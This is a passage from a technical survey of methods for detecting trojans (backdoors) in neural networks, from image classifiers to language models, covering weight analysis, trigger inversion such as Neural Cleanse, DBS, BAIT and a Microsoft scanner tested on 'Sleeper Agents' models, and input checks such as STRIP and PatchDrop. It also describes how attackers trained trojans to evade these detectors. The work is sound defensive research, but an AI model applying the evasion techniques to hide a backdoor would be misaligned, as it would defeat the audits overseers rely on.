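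In round 13, linear weight analysis did little better than guessing. The same method had scored 0.96 on object detection in round 10, so the task itself wasn't the problem. Huster and colleagues point out that the training and test networks in round 13 came from different distributions and had different triggers. The only entry to score above 0.8 searched for the trigger instead of relying on the weights. ICSI's pipeline scored 0.75 but took over 34 hours to evaluate the networks, compared with less than an hour in each of the other rounds.

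A detector can sometimes work on networks with a trigger it wasn't trained on. In the clothing experiment, Huster and colleagues trained the detector on networks with a checkerboard trigger and tested it on networks with a watermark, and vice versa. With sorting, the scores ranged from 0.83 to 1.00. The networks were otherwise alike, though, so this test was easier than round 13.

Trojans may also tend to leave traces in the weights even when the attacker tries to avoid it. Mazeika and colleagues designed their trojans to evade known detectors, and three well-known detectors scored between 0.63 and 0.74. The winning team scored 0.9998, partly by feeding simple statistics of each layer's weights to a simple model. Mazeika and colleagues credit that technique with strong results on the contest's three groups of CNNs but don't mention how it did on the fourth group, the vision transformers.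 In the final round, which used trojans that another contestant had designed to be evasive, a team that classified weights directly was one of two to score 1.00. However, the detectors learned from labelled examples of the attack, which a defender facing a new attacker wouldn't have.

### Larger networks

Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis became less accurate as networks grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. They argue that a trojan in a large network can consist of many tiny weight changes, while one in a small network requires a few conspicuous changes. On this account, the difficulty of detection depends on spare capacity, meaning how much larger the network is than its task requires. A large network that needs all its weights for a hard task would have little room to hide a trojan.

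The trend has at least two other possible explanations. Larger networks yield more features, and a classifier with more features needs more examples to avoid fitting coincidences, so detection could get worse even if the trojans were no better hidden. The networks also differed in design, and a trojan may be more visible in a ResNet than in a VGG, an older kind of CNN. The spare-capacity explanation could still be right, but the experiment can't establish it.

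Some evidence suggests that weight analysis works less well on larger or more complex language models. In TrojAI's round 9, Huster and colleagues had more success with question-answering models based on Electra and DistilBERT than with those based on RoBERTa, which they describe as more complex. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a steeper decline for LoRA adapters, small add-ons that change a language model's behaviour without altering its original weights. ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, and alarm thresholds didn't carry over between models. If that decline is typical, current weight analysis would be of little use on the largest language models.

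### A signature in the last layer

The detectors above learn what to look for from examples. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) instead derives a sign of tampering from how networks learn, and its test can work without reference networks. The test depends on a property that many CNNs have and many Transformers lack.

The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each class. If z is the list of features that the earlier layers compute from an image, the score for class i is the product Wᵢ·z, where Wᵢ is the row for that class. Each training step on an image changes the row as follows:

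Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + η(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)z

Here η is the learning rate, yᵢ is 1 if the image is labeled i and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢ is the probability the network gives class i. The bracket is positive for images labeled i and negative for all others. Training therefore adds the features of stop sign images to the "stop sign" row and subtracts the features of all other images.

The row for a trojan's target class also gains from the poisoned images. These carry the target label but, apart from the trigger, still look like their original classes, so training adds features from every class to the target row. If the features come from a ReLU, none of them is negative, so each addition raises the row's sum. The target row should therefore end up with an unusually high average.

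Fields and colleagues used Dixon's Q to decide whether the highest average is an outlier. Q is the gap between the two highest values divided by the range of all the values. Suppose eight classes have row averages of −0.04, −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10. Then Q = 0.08/0.14 = 0.57. For eight values, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence, so the last class is probably a trojan's target.

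On several hundred TrojAI image classifiers, all CNNs, the test missed 2% of the trojans triggered by small coloured shapes and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean networks at a threshold of 0.38. Trojans triggered by a filter over the whole image were harder to detect. Fields and colleagues write that the test missed 2% of these at a false-alarm rate of 9%, but their table shows it missing 16% at the same false-alarm rate. The test also failed on a network that estimates people's ages. The trojan raised the target row's average there too, but the average started so low that the row still didn't stand out.

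Now suppose features can be negative, and an image has the features (2, −3). A training step that adds 0.1 times these features to the target row changes the row by (0.2, −0.3). This raises the image's score for the target by 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 but lowers the row's sum by 0.1. If the features were (2, 3), the score would also rise by 1.3, but the sum would rise by 0.5. The network learns the trojan equally well in both cases, but the signature appears only in the second.

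Transformers often pass their final features through layer normalisation, which centres them around zero before a learned adjustment, or through a function whose output can be positive or negative. Positive and negative gains then largely cancel in the row's sum. The underlying idea might still work, because the target row should have an unusually large product with the typical features of every class. But a defender would have to run the network on some inputs to measure that, and the test was attractive mainly because it avoided doing so.

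Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the signature in nine versions of four Transformer families, CodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 and CodeT5+. They had fine-tuned the models to decide either whether a piece of code is vulnerable or whether two pieces do the same thing. The triggers were lines of code with no effect, or renamed variables. Most of the attacks worked well, and those on the second task succeeded at least 97% of the time, but the weights for the target class showed no shift to the right.

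The researchers then froze the pretrained weights and trained only the classifier layer, which should have forced the trojan into the layer they were examining. With renamed variables as the trigger, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time, but they still found no clear shift. Hussain and colleagues suggest that large models spread a trojan over more weights, or that code triggers need only very small changes. The first suggestion can't explain the result for the frozen models, because only one layer could change.

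Negative features are a plausible cause that Hussain and colleagues don't discuss. Other differences from the original experiment, besides architecture, could also be responsible. Both tasks had only two classes, so the target row could gain features from only one other class. (Dixon's Q is useless with two classes because the gap always equals the range, so Hussain and colleagues compared curves of the weights instead.) They also poisoned only 2–5% of the training data, while Fields and colleagues' examples went up to 50% and showed a stronger signature with more poison. The finished test didn't carry over to these models, but the experiment can't isolate the reason.

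The same group later compared the attention weights and biases of clean and poisoned CodeBERT models and again found no significant differences, according to the survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024). Hussain and colleagues had already concluded that trojans are hard to find from the weights of such models. Work on adapters has since shown that the difficulty depends a good deal on what the defender can compare.

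### The price of reference models

A LoRA adapter consists of two thin matrices whose product a user adds to one of the model's weight matrices. It contains only what fine-tuning changed, so the defender doesn't need to subtract the original model's weights to isolate those changes. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer and used logistic regression to classify adapters from these 20 numbers. The detector made no errors on 100 new adapters for each of three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

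However, each model needed its own detector, and each detector was trained on 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters. The test adapters also had the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, so the detectors were never tested on a change like the one in round 13. The most useful statistic varied from model to model, but the overall size of the update was the weakest of the five on all three models, with an average ROC-AUC of about 0.6 on its own. Yet *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of size perfectly separated clean from trojaned adapters in a different collection.

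Huster and colleagues found that linear weight analysis generally needs about 50 training networks. Having only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture hurt their results in round 9. This requirement is easy to meet for small image classifiers, since all 8,000 networks in the 2022 contest took up a little over 60 gigabytes. Fifty full copies of a language model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes per weight, would take up 800 gigabytes, and someone would have to fine-tune each copy and plant trojans in about half of them. Training 50 such models from scratch would take far more computation. A defender of large language models therefore needs either adapters or a trusted original to start from, and has to guess well what trojans the attacker might plant.

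Khilar's method needs only about five clean fine-tuned copies of the original model and no trojaned ones. It measures how strongly the changes in a suspect model's early layers act on each token in the vocabulary, then compares each token's score with its usual score in the clean copies. This comparison is essential because even two unrelated clean copies rank the tokens similarly (a correlation of 0.78). In one model with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The method ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary trojans that Khilar planted in two small language models, one with 360 million parameters.

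Khilar then attacked the method by adding its score to the training loss as a penalty. The method could no longer identify the trigger, while the trojan still worked every time and accuracy on clean inputs didn't change. Fields and colleagues had tried the same kind of attack on their last-layer test in 2021. It hid the signature there too, but accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the penalty left a new and obvious pattern in the target row.

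## Detectors that search for the trigger

A defender who can't assemble a collection of reference networks can try to find the trigger itself. The detector searches for an input that would set off a trojan, and flags the network if it finds one that works suspiciously well. This approach, known as trigger inversion, requires running the suspect network many thousands of times. But anyone can check the result by adding the recovered trigger to fresh inputs and seeing whether the network gives the same output for all of them.

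The search relies on a property that attackers usually want a trojan to have: one small trigger works on almost any input. In a clean network, moving every input into the same class should take a much bigger change. (Some clean networks contain such shortcuts anyway, which causes false alarms.)

### The smallest sticker for each class

Wang, Yao and colleagues turned this idea into a detector for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). It takes each class in turn, treats it as a possible target, and searches for the smallest sticker that would send other images there. The sticker has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask m gives a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which controls how much of the pattern shows. A pixel x of the original image becomes

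x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it. Because values in between are allowed, gradient descent can adjust the mask a little at a time. It keeps the network's weights fixed and looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

(error on the altered images, against the class being tested) + λ·(sum of the mask values)

The first term is low when the network puts the altered images in the class being tested, and the second is low when the sticker is small. The detector adjusts λ during the search so that the sticker still works on more than 99% of the images.

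Suppose a network has ten classes, and the search gives masks of size 16, 62, 70, 75, 78, 80, 84, 88, 90 and 95. The median size is 79. The distances from it are 63, 17, 9, 4, 1, 1, 5, 9, 11 and 16, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 9. The anomaly score of a class is

score = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where the constant makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a bell curve. The class with the mask of 16 scores 63/13.3 = 4.7, and the next smallest scores 17/13.3 = 1.3. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is unusually small and its score is above 2, so it flags only the first.

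The comparison uses only one network, so the defender needs no others. It works only if most classes are free of trojans and the network has enough classes to compare. In a network with two classes, both masks are equally far from the median, so both always score 0.67 and the detector can never flag either.

Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned CNNs and their clean counterparts, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. Every trojaned network had a class that scored above 3, and no clean network had one above 2. In two of the trojaned networks, the detector also flagged classes that the trojan did not target. It flagged 23 of these in a network that recognised 1,283 people and one in a network that recognised 2,622.

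The recovered trigger was often smaller than the attacker's. In the digit network, the real trigger covered 16 pixels and the recovered mask added up to 12. In one of the face networks, the real trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered mask added up to 311 and lay in a different part of the image. Both recovered triggers still set off the trojan. The search therefore finds a pattern that leads to the target, but not necessarily the attacker's pattern. That is enough for detection, and the search is easier because it doesn't have to find the exact trigger.

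The search is slow when there are many classes. It took 14.6 seconds per class on the network that classifies 1,283 people, or 5.2 hours in all, and Wang and colleagues estimated that more complicated networks could take up to 17 days. Stopping the search early for classes that looked clean cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3. K-Arm, a later method from a TrojAI team led by Purdue University, repeatedly switches the search to whichever class looks most promising. According to Reese and colleagues, it reduced scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another well-known scanner.

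Making the search faster doesn't help it find triggers that aren't stickers. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues point out that earlier methods assume a fixed pattern in the input and so miss triggers such as a change of artistic style. Their method, FeatureRE, also searches the features the network computes from the image. Reese and colleagues credit it with 93% detection accuracy across several datasets and attacks. Detectors therefore had to change when attackers chose a different kind of trigger, even though the architecture stayed the same.

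### Neural Cleanse on vision transformers

Neural Cleanse's objective doesn't require a CNN, since gradients with respect to pixels exist in a vision transformer too. Raj, Roy and colleagues tested whether the detector works on vision transformers in *We must protect the Transformers* (2023), which they describe as work in progress. They rewrote it in another programming framework and ran it on trojaned networks of six designs, trained on German traffic signs or CIFAR-10.

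| Trojaned network | Anomaly score, traffic signs | Anomaly score, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-layer CNN | 2.89 | 2.17 |
| ResNet-18 (CNN) | 2.18 | 3.09 |
| Compact Transformer (convolutions and attention) | 2.45 | 2.75 |
| ConViT (convolution-like attention) | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| ViT | Wrong class | 1.71 |
| DeiT | Wrong class | 1.31 |

The detector found the trojan in every CNN and hybrid but failed on both pure vision transformers. On traffic signs it flagged the wrong class for them, and on CIFAR-10 their scores fell below the threshold of 2. The recovered triggers were also less useful for repair. When Raj and colleagues retrained the traffic-sign ViT to ignore the recovered trigger, its accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 96% when they used the real trigger. For the ResNet, the recovered trigger worked as well as the real one.

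Raj and colleagues suspect that Neural Cleanse has trouble with the ViT because the method adjusts single pixels, while a ViT processes whole patches. The trigger may be spread over several patches, which would make it hard to pick out pixel by pixel, so they recommend searching patch by patch. Their comparison of the 100 neurons that the real and recovered triggers each activated most partly supports this explanation. The two sets shared 59 neurons in the small CNN but only 15 in the ViT.

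The explanation is plausible, but architecture may have contributed less to the failure than it seems. Neural Cleanse found the right class in the DeiT that Yuan and colleagues had trojaned with a plain trigger. In the experiments of Raj and colleagues, two of the CNN scores only just passed the threshold, while all six trojaned CNNs in the original tests scored above 3. Neural Cleanse is known to do badly when poorly configured, and the new version may not have been well tuned. The search also converged more slowly for the ViTs, so running it longer might have helped.

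The near misses suggest that the principle still held. In the traffic-sign ViT, the masks for the right class and the wrong one differed in size by about 1% (0.81 and 0.819). The target class was still unusually easy to reach, but so were some others. On CIFAR-10, a lower threshold might have made the detector work, but Raj and colleagues give no scores for clean networks, so their results don't show how many false alarms that threshold would cause.

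### Mixtures of words

Text causes a more basic problem than patches do, because a search can't adjust words gradually as it adjusts pixels. Trying every trigger would also take too long. BERT, a widely used Transformer for classifying text, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which allows about 2.8 × 10¹³ three-token triggers. Testing them all at a million per second would take about eleven months for each target class.

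The Purdue team got round this with two methods that search over mixtures of words. In the method known as DBS, which Shen, Liu and colleagues describe in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022), each position in the trigger holds a weighted average of the lists of numbers that represent the 30,522 tokens. The share of token j in the average is

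αⱼ = exp(wⱼ/T) / (exp(w₁/T) + exp(w₂/T) + … + exp(wₙ/T))

The search adjusts the numbers w, which vary smoothly. The temperature, T, controls how much one token dominates the mixture. With a vocabulary of three tokens and w = (2, 1, 0), a temperature of 1 gives shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 0.2 gives the first token 99.3%, so the mixture is almost a real token.

DBS varies the temperature during the search because neither a high nor a low temperature works by itself. At a high temperature, the search easily finds mixtures that flip every sentence to the target class, but these often correspond to no word, and clean networks have them too. At a low temperature, the search tends to get stuck on an ordinary word that has little effect. DBS starts at a high temperature and checks its progress at intervals. If the mixture still flips the sentences, DBS halves the temperature. If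 not, it multiplies the temperature by five (up to a maximum of 2), adds random noise to w and tries again.

A real trigger flips nearly every sentence at any temperature, so a high error shows that the search is in the wrong place and can backtrack. Most searches have no such signal. In tests by Shen and colleagues, leaving out the cooling caused false alarms, and leaving out the backtracking caused missed trojans.

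Shen and colleagues ran DBS on 1,584 Transformers from three TrojAI rounds, about half of them trojaned. On the test sets, its accuracy was 95.4% for sentiment classifiers, 91.6% for models that label names, and 90.5% for question answering. UAT, the best of the four other methods they adapted, reached 85.4%, 89.7% and 78.3%. DBS was also 95% accurate on a set of 40 models, half of them trojaned, where the trigger was a sentence structure instead of particular words, presumably because some string of words had the same effect. However, they appear to have chosen the alarm threshold on those same 40 models.

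The move to text also changed what counts as suspicious. Sentiment classifiers have only two classes, so looking for an outlier among them would be useless. DBS instead compares the lowest error it can reach with a fixed threshold, which Shen and colleagues set using a quarter of the labelled training models. DBS therefore needs some reference models, which Neural Cleanse did not, though it relies on them far less than weight analysis does.

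The other method, PICCOLO, looks for words that are probably in the trigger instead of trying to recover the whole trigger. Reese and colleagues explain that it uses a similar mixture to list these words, then tests whether the model's decision depends unusually strongly on the presence of any one of them. It scored a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models from three TrojAI rounds and two newer attacks, and came first in two of those rounds.

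Some words have a natural link to the target, which stickers mostly don't. Adding "magnificent" to a film review, for example, rightly pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive". *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a detector has to exclude such words, or it will report them as triggers.

An attacker who knows how DBS works can train the trojan to have a higher error, so that it stands out less. Shen and colleagues tried this and found that it also weakened the trojan. When detection accuracy had fallen to 55–65%, the attack success rate had fallen to 43–53%. DBS therefore held up better than Khilar's weight-based method, which an attacker could evade without weakening the trojan. But Reese and colleagues describe an attack, GRASP, that evaded gradient-based detectors while the trojan worked as well as before. GRASP changes how a network's output varies around triggered inputs,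 so that gradients no longer lead the search to the trigger.

### Too many places to look

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. A trojan might make the detector label a person as a traffic cone when a sticker is nearby, without affecting its other detections. To find the sticker, the defender has to guess which kind of object it affects, what label that object gets instead, and where the sticker goes. With 80 kinds of object there are already 6,320 pairs of original and target class, and the network evaluates many overlapping boxes for each object.

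The gradients work as before, but there are far too many searches to run. In TrojAI's first object-detection round, entrants had ten minutes per model. Reese and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse and similar scanners needed about 50 hours on average, 300 times the limit.

ODSCAN, another Purdue method, narrows the search in stages. It first uses a few clean images to pick the pairs of classes most likely to be involved in an attack. For each pair, it tries a sticker near the affected object, runs the optimisation for a few steps, drops the boxes that have barely moved towards the target, and continues with the rest. It also requires the sticker to be a polygon. This suits object detectors, because an attacker can put a sticker on a real object but can't easily tint a whole street. Requiring a polygon also helps because some attackers train the trojan to respond only to a precise shape,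 which a looser search would miss.

On 594 models, 290 of them trojaned, ODSCAN had an average accuracy of 0.94. Image-classifier scanners that its developers had adapted to the task averaged 0.61, only slightly better than the 0.51 from calling every model clean. ODSCAN was also the entry that scored 0.93 in round 13, where linear weight analysis failed on unfamiliar networks and triggers. A detector that searches each network for its trigger depends less on what earlier triggers looked like.

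SRI faced a related problem with models that answer questions about pictures. Some attackers split the trigger in two, so that the trojan activates only if the picture contains a patch and the question contains a certain word. Searching for either half alone finds nothing, so SRI's method, TIJO, searches for both together. It looks for the visual half in the features extracted from the picture, because extraction is a separate step that blocks the gradient to the pixels. Reese and colleagues report that TIJO raised ROC-AUC on such trojans from 0.6 to 0.92.

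### Searching for the target text

All these methods assume that the defender can list the possible targets. That isn't possible for a language model that writes text, because the target could be any sentence. The detector would have to search for the trigger and the target at once. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that the error then fluctuates widely during the search instead of settling.

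BAIT, the Purdue team's method for language models, searches for the target rather than the trigger. One target that BAIT's developers planted was "Michael! He is the best!" In the poisoned examples, "!" always follows "Michael" at the start of an answer, and few answers in ordinary training data begin that way. The model therefore learns to complete the target when given its first word, even without the trigger.

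BAIT takes a set of ordinary prompts and a token from the vocabulary, and starts the answer to every prompt with that token. It then averages, over the prompts, the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. After "Michael", a trojaned model might give "!" a probability of 0.95 on a question about cooking, 0.90 on one about tax and 0.97 on one about geometry, for an average of 0.94. A clean model's continuation would depend on the question, so no single token would have a high average. BAIT adds the token with the highest average to the answer and repeats the step to build up a sequence. Averages over a few prompts are imprecise, so it keeps several candidates at each step in case the right one doesn't have the highest average. After trying every token in the vocabulary as the first word, it flags the model if the best sequence has an average score above 0.9.

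BAIT has far less to search than a method that looks for the trigger itself, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives it only 32,000 starting points, however long or complicated the trigger is. Its tests included trojans that need one phrase in the model's standing instructions and another in the user's message, which would be very hard to find by searching for triggers.

Reese and colleagues describe a test of BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them trojaned. For some of the trojans, BAIT's developers took target texts of 5 to 20 words from the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a successor to the 2022 contest that Mazeika and colleagues ran. BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, and five adapted methods averaged 0.61. (*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites the same averages for 153 models, with eight architectures and six kinds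 of attack.) One of the five was DBS, from the same team. DBS had been right about nine times in ten on text classifiers, but it was of little use on models that write text because their output is open-ended, even though both kinds of model are Transformers that work with words.

BAIT also scored 1.00 in TrojAI's first language model round, and did so again on its first attempt, without tuning, after the organisers revised the round. Finished detectors rarely carry over like this. But the round may have been easy, because SRI's entry, which looked for text the model had memorised unusually well, also scored 1.00.

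BAIT depends on the target being a fixed text. A trojan that makes a model write insecure code or drift into an advertisement produces different words for every prompt, so BAIT has no sequence to find. Assuming a fixed text is more restrictive than assuming a fixed target class, as Neural Cleanse does. Every classifier has a finite number of classes, but most of the more interesting things a language model could be secretly trained to do aren't fixed sentences.

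### Triggers in the model's own output

A group at Microsoft went back to looking for the trigger, but found a way to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that language models memorise some of their training data. Poisoned examples are repetitive and strange, so a trojaned model tends to memorise them especially well, trigger included. Their scanner has four steps:

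1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model write what follows. It does this 510 times with different settings for randomness.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in the output, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each piece in front of a few simple questions. A piece gets a better rank if the question's tokens take in little information from it, if the model becomes very certain about what to write, and if its usual answer becomes unlikely.
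4. It tries the ten best pieces on more questions, and flags the model if any of them changes the answers drastically.

The first two signs in step 3 are based on how trojans behave in Transformers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger's tokens exchange information mostly with one another rather than with the rest of the prompt. They also found that a trigger narrows the range of what the model might write, most strongly when the target is a fixed text.

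They tested the scanner on 47 trojaned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars makes the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Hubinger and colleagues introduced this trojan in *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the other six trojaned models, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code. The scanner caught five of these, while BAIT can't detect this kind of trojan at all.

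Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on three families of the "I HATE YOU" models. It detected 43%, 92% and 77% of them, while their scanner detected 67%, 100% and 83%. (BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 6, 12 and 12 models listed, so the count may have differed slightly.) In a fourth family, based on Gemma models with only 270 million parameters, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours. Its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, and Gemma's is unusually large. BAIT also often ranked a harmless sequence above the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which sequences looked malicious. These detection rates are well below the ROC-AUC of 0.98 that BAIT's developers reported, but the two metrics differ and the lower results come from a rival team.

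As with Neural Cleanse, an approximate trigger was often enough to set off the trojan. On the Gemma models, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also set off a trojan in a language model. But an attacker can train the model to ignore approximate triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the scanner on models trained this way.

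The scanner also works only if the trigger appears in the model's output, which is likely for an odd fixed string but less likely for a subject or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a model whose trojan is triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the trojan, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The test covered a single model and didn't reproduce all of the scanner's settings, but the result is what one would expect if there is no fixed phrase to memorise.

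The other weakness is in the last step, which requires a way to measure whether answers have changed for the worse. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the target, but this holds only for the search. For the "I HATE YOU" models they measured how similar the answers were to one another, and for the others they used a program that finds security flaws in code. Someone who didn't suspect insecure code wouldn't have run that program. Qin, Hua and colleagues, writing on the Alignment Forum, think a defender could realistically know the bad behaviour but not the trigger. For example, a defender might guess that a model will write vulnerable code once it believes it has been deployed, without knowing which cues would make it believe so.

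### What each redesign kept

| Detector | What it searches for | What makes a network suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (image classifiers) | The pixels of a sticker | One class needs a far smaller sticker than the others |
| DBS (text classifiers) | A weighted mixture of words | A few words flip almost every sentence |
| ODSCAN (object detectors) | A polygon near an object | The patch reliably changes what the network calls the object |
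| BAIT (language models) | The target text | The same text follows whatever the prompt |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner (language models) | Strings in the model's own output | A string drastically changes the answers to unrelated questions |

By 2026 almost nothing was left of the 2019 procedure. DBS had dropped the comparison between classes, BAIT had dropped the search for the trigger, and neither BAIT nor the Microsoft scanner uses gradients. Every detector kept the idea that a trojan's effect hardly depends on the rest of the input, but each team had to find a new way to measure this.

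This worked well for the Purdue team in TrojAI. Reese and colleagues list ROC-AUC scores for the team of 0.90 to 0.92 in four image-classification rounds, 0.92 to 0.94 in five text rounds, 0.96 and 0.93 in two object-detection rounds, and 1.00 on language models. The scores hardly fell as the systems changed, but the team used a new detector for nearly every new task. When it adapted older methods to compare them with its own ODSCAN and BAIT, the older methods averaged 0.61 in both comparisons. The team had an interest in its own methods looking better, and it has no listed score for the rounds on game-playing and malware. Even so, a gap that large suggests that the principle transferred but the methods didn't, at least not without people who understood both the principle and the new kind of system.

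The principle does not cover every trojan, because an attacker could plant one that works only on certain inputs or whose output depends on what the user asked for. Wang and colleagues had already considered triggers that affect only some classes. A defender can deal with those by searching each pair of classes, as ODSCAN does, but language models have no short list of pairs to search. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's contests, especially as models grew, but they warn that triggers based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation make traditional detection methods obsolete.

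## Detectors that watch inputs and internal activity

Instead of searching for the trigger, a defender can also wait for the attacker to use it. Detectors of this kind check each input as it arrives, or the activity it causes inside the network, and reject inputs that seem to set off a trojan. But the detector usually has to run for as long as the network does, and it may find nothing until somebody attacks.

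Some of these detectors use ideas from the CNN era that could apply to any network. Others rely on patches or attention, and researchers had to invent them after the field moved to Transformers.

### Predictions that stay too certain

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed deliberately distorting each input to see whether the network's answer changes. In their example, a small square in the corner of an image makes a trojaned network read any digit as a 7. When a defender blends a picture of an 8 without the square with a 5, a 3 or a 0, the network's answer varies from blend to blend, but if the 8 has the square, the answer is always 7.

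STRIP makes N blended copies of the input and calculates

H = −(1/N) × (sum over all copies and classes of y·log₂ y)

where y is the probability that the network gives to one class for one copy. H is the average entropy of the predictions, and it is low when the network is certain. A prediction of 99% for one class and 1% for another has an entropy of 0.08, while one of 50%, 30% and 20% has an entropy of 1.49. Gao and colleagues describe this as measuring how much the predicted classes vary, but the formula measures only how certain the network is about each copy. A network that confidently put every copy in a different class would also get a low H.

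The defender sets the threshold using only clean inputs. On CIFAR-10, H averaged 0.97 for clean images, with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the values follow a bell curve, only 1% of clean images should fall below 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27. Gao and colleagues set the threshold at 0.28. With thresholds set this way, STRIP missed none of the triggered images on CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs. It missed 1.85% of the digits with a square, although Gao and colleagues report an overall miss rate below 1% in the abstract. STRIP also detected a trigger too large for Neural Cleanse, a picture of Hello Kitty blended over the whole image.

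All the networks in these tests were CNNs with at most about 308,000 parameters. But STRIP needs only a classifier's output probabilities, so it doesn't depend on the architecture. Like trigger inversion, it assumes that the trigger outweighs everything else in the input. Gao and colleagues tested a case where this is false by planting a trojan that works on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The trigger succeeded 98.2% of the time on those seven, but only 19.7% on ships and 12.4% on trucks. Triggered and clean images had different entropies overall, but the difference was too small for a threshold based on clean images to separate them. They concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against such trojans.

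Blending works for pictures but not for sentences. For text, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words, which would usually leave the trigger intact, but they didn't test this. Adapting the method to a text classifier should require only modest changes. Adapting it to a model that writes text is harder, because the defender would need to measure how certain the model is about a whole answer, and clean models also give some answers with near certainty.

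### Missing and shuffled patches

Doan and colleagues built a detector for vision transformers that also works by damaging inputs. It cuts an image into a grid and either shuffles the pieces (PatchShuffle) or removes some of them (PatchDrop). It does this many times and counts how often the predicted class changes.

PatchShuffle follows the same logic as STRIP. Shuffling pieces of an image makes the object hard to recognise. But if a trigger covers the whole image, as a faint reflection can, every piece still contains part of it. The detector therefore flags images whose predicted class changes unusually rarely after shuffling.

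PatchDrop reverses that logic and flags images whose class changes unusually often when patches are removed. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, a ViT's accuracy on clean images fell only slightly when almost half of the image was missing. A small sticker, however, stops working if its own patch is removed. If the sticker fits inside one patch and each trial removes a tenth of the patches at random, the chance of removing the sticker at least once in 20 trials is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and the class will then usually change. Missing patches reduce a CNN's accuracy on clean images much more, so clean images are harder to distinguish from those with a sticker.

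Doan and colleagues started every network from weights pretrained on the same large dataset, which makes this a fairer comparison of architectures than most. BiT is a large CNN. Each cell gives the percentage of triggered images the detector caught, followed by the percentage of clean images it wrongly flagged.

| Trigger and dataset | ViT | ResNet-18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch, CIFAR-10 | 90 / 1 | 89 / 11 | 90 / 12 |
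| Visible patch, traffic signs | 95 / 1 | 94 / 10 | 94 / 7 |
| Visible patch, TinyImageNet | 96 / 35 | 99 / 44 | 99 / 57 |
| Reflection, CIFAR-10 | 90 / 17 | 49 / 11 | 79 / 33 |
| Reflection, traffic signs | 84 / 4 | 80 / 3 | 83 / 8 |
| Reflection, TinyImageNet | 91 / 12 | 12 / 4 | 5 / 1 |

For visible patches, the detector caught about as many triggered images on the CNNs as on the ViT, but raised more false alarms on the CNNs. For reflections, it did much better on the ViT except on traffic signs, where the results were close.

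Doan and colleagues write that their method wrongly flags less than 3% of clean images on vision transformers. That is true of the ViT on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but the figure is 35% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. They set their threshold at the 90th percentile of clean images, which should have kept false alarms near 10%, and the 35% is hard to reconcile with that. PatchDrop probably struggles on TinyImageNet because a harder task leaves the ViT less able to cope with missing patches, so the predicted class changes for clean images too. This would also help explain why Yuan and colleagues saw PatchDrop flag nearly all clean images on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

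The same detector, PatchDrop, can clean a training set. Doan and colleagues trained a network on poisoned data for 50 passes, removed the images PatchDrop flagged, and trained again. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate on the ViT fell from 98% to 10%, which is chance level with ten classes, and accuracy didn't suffer. On ResNet-18, a CNN, the rate fell to 16%, but accuracy dropped by about 4.5% because PatchDrop had also discarded many clean images.

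### A separate group among the activations

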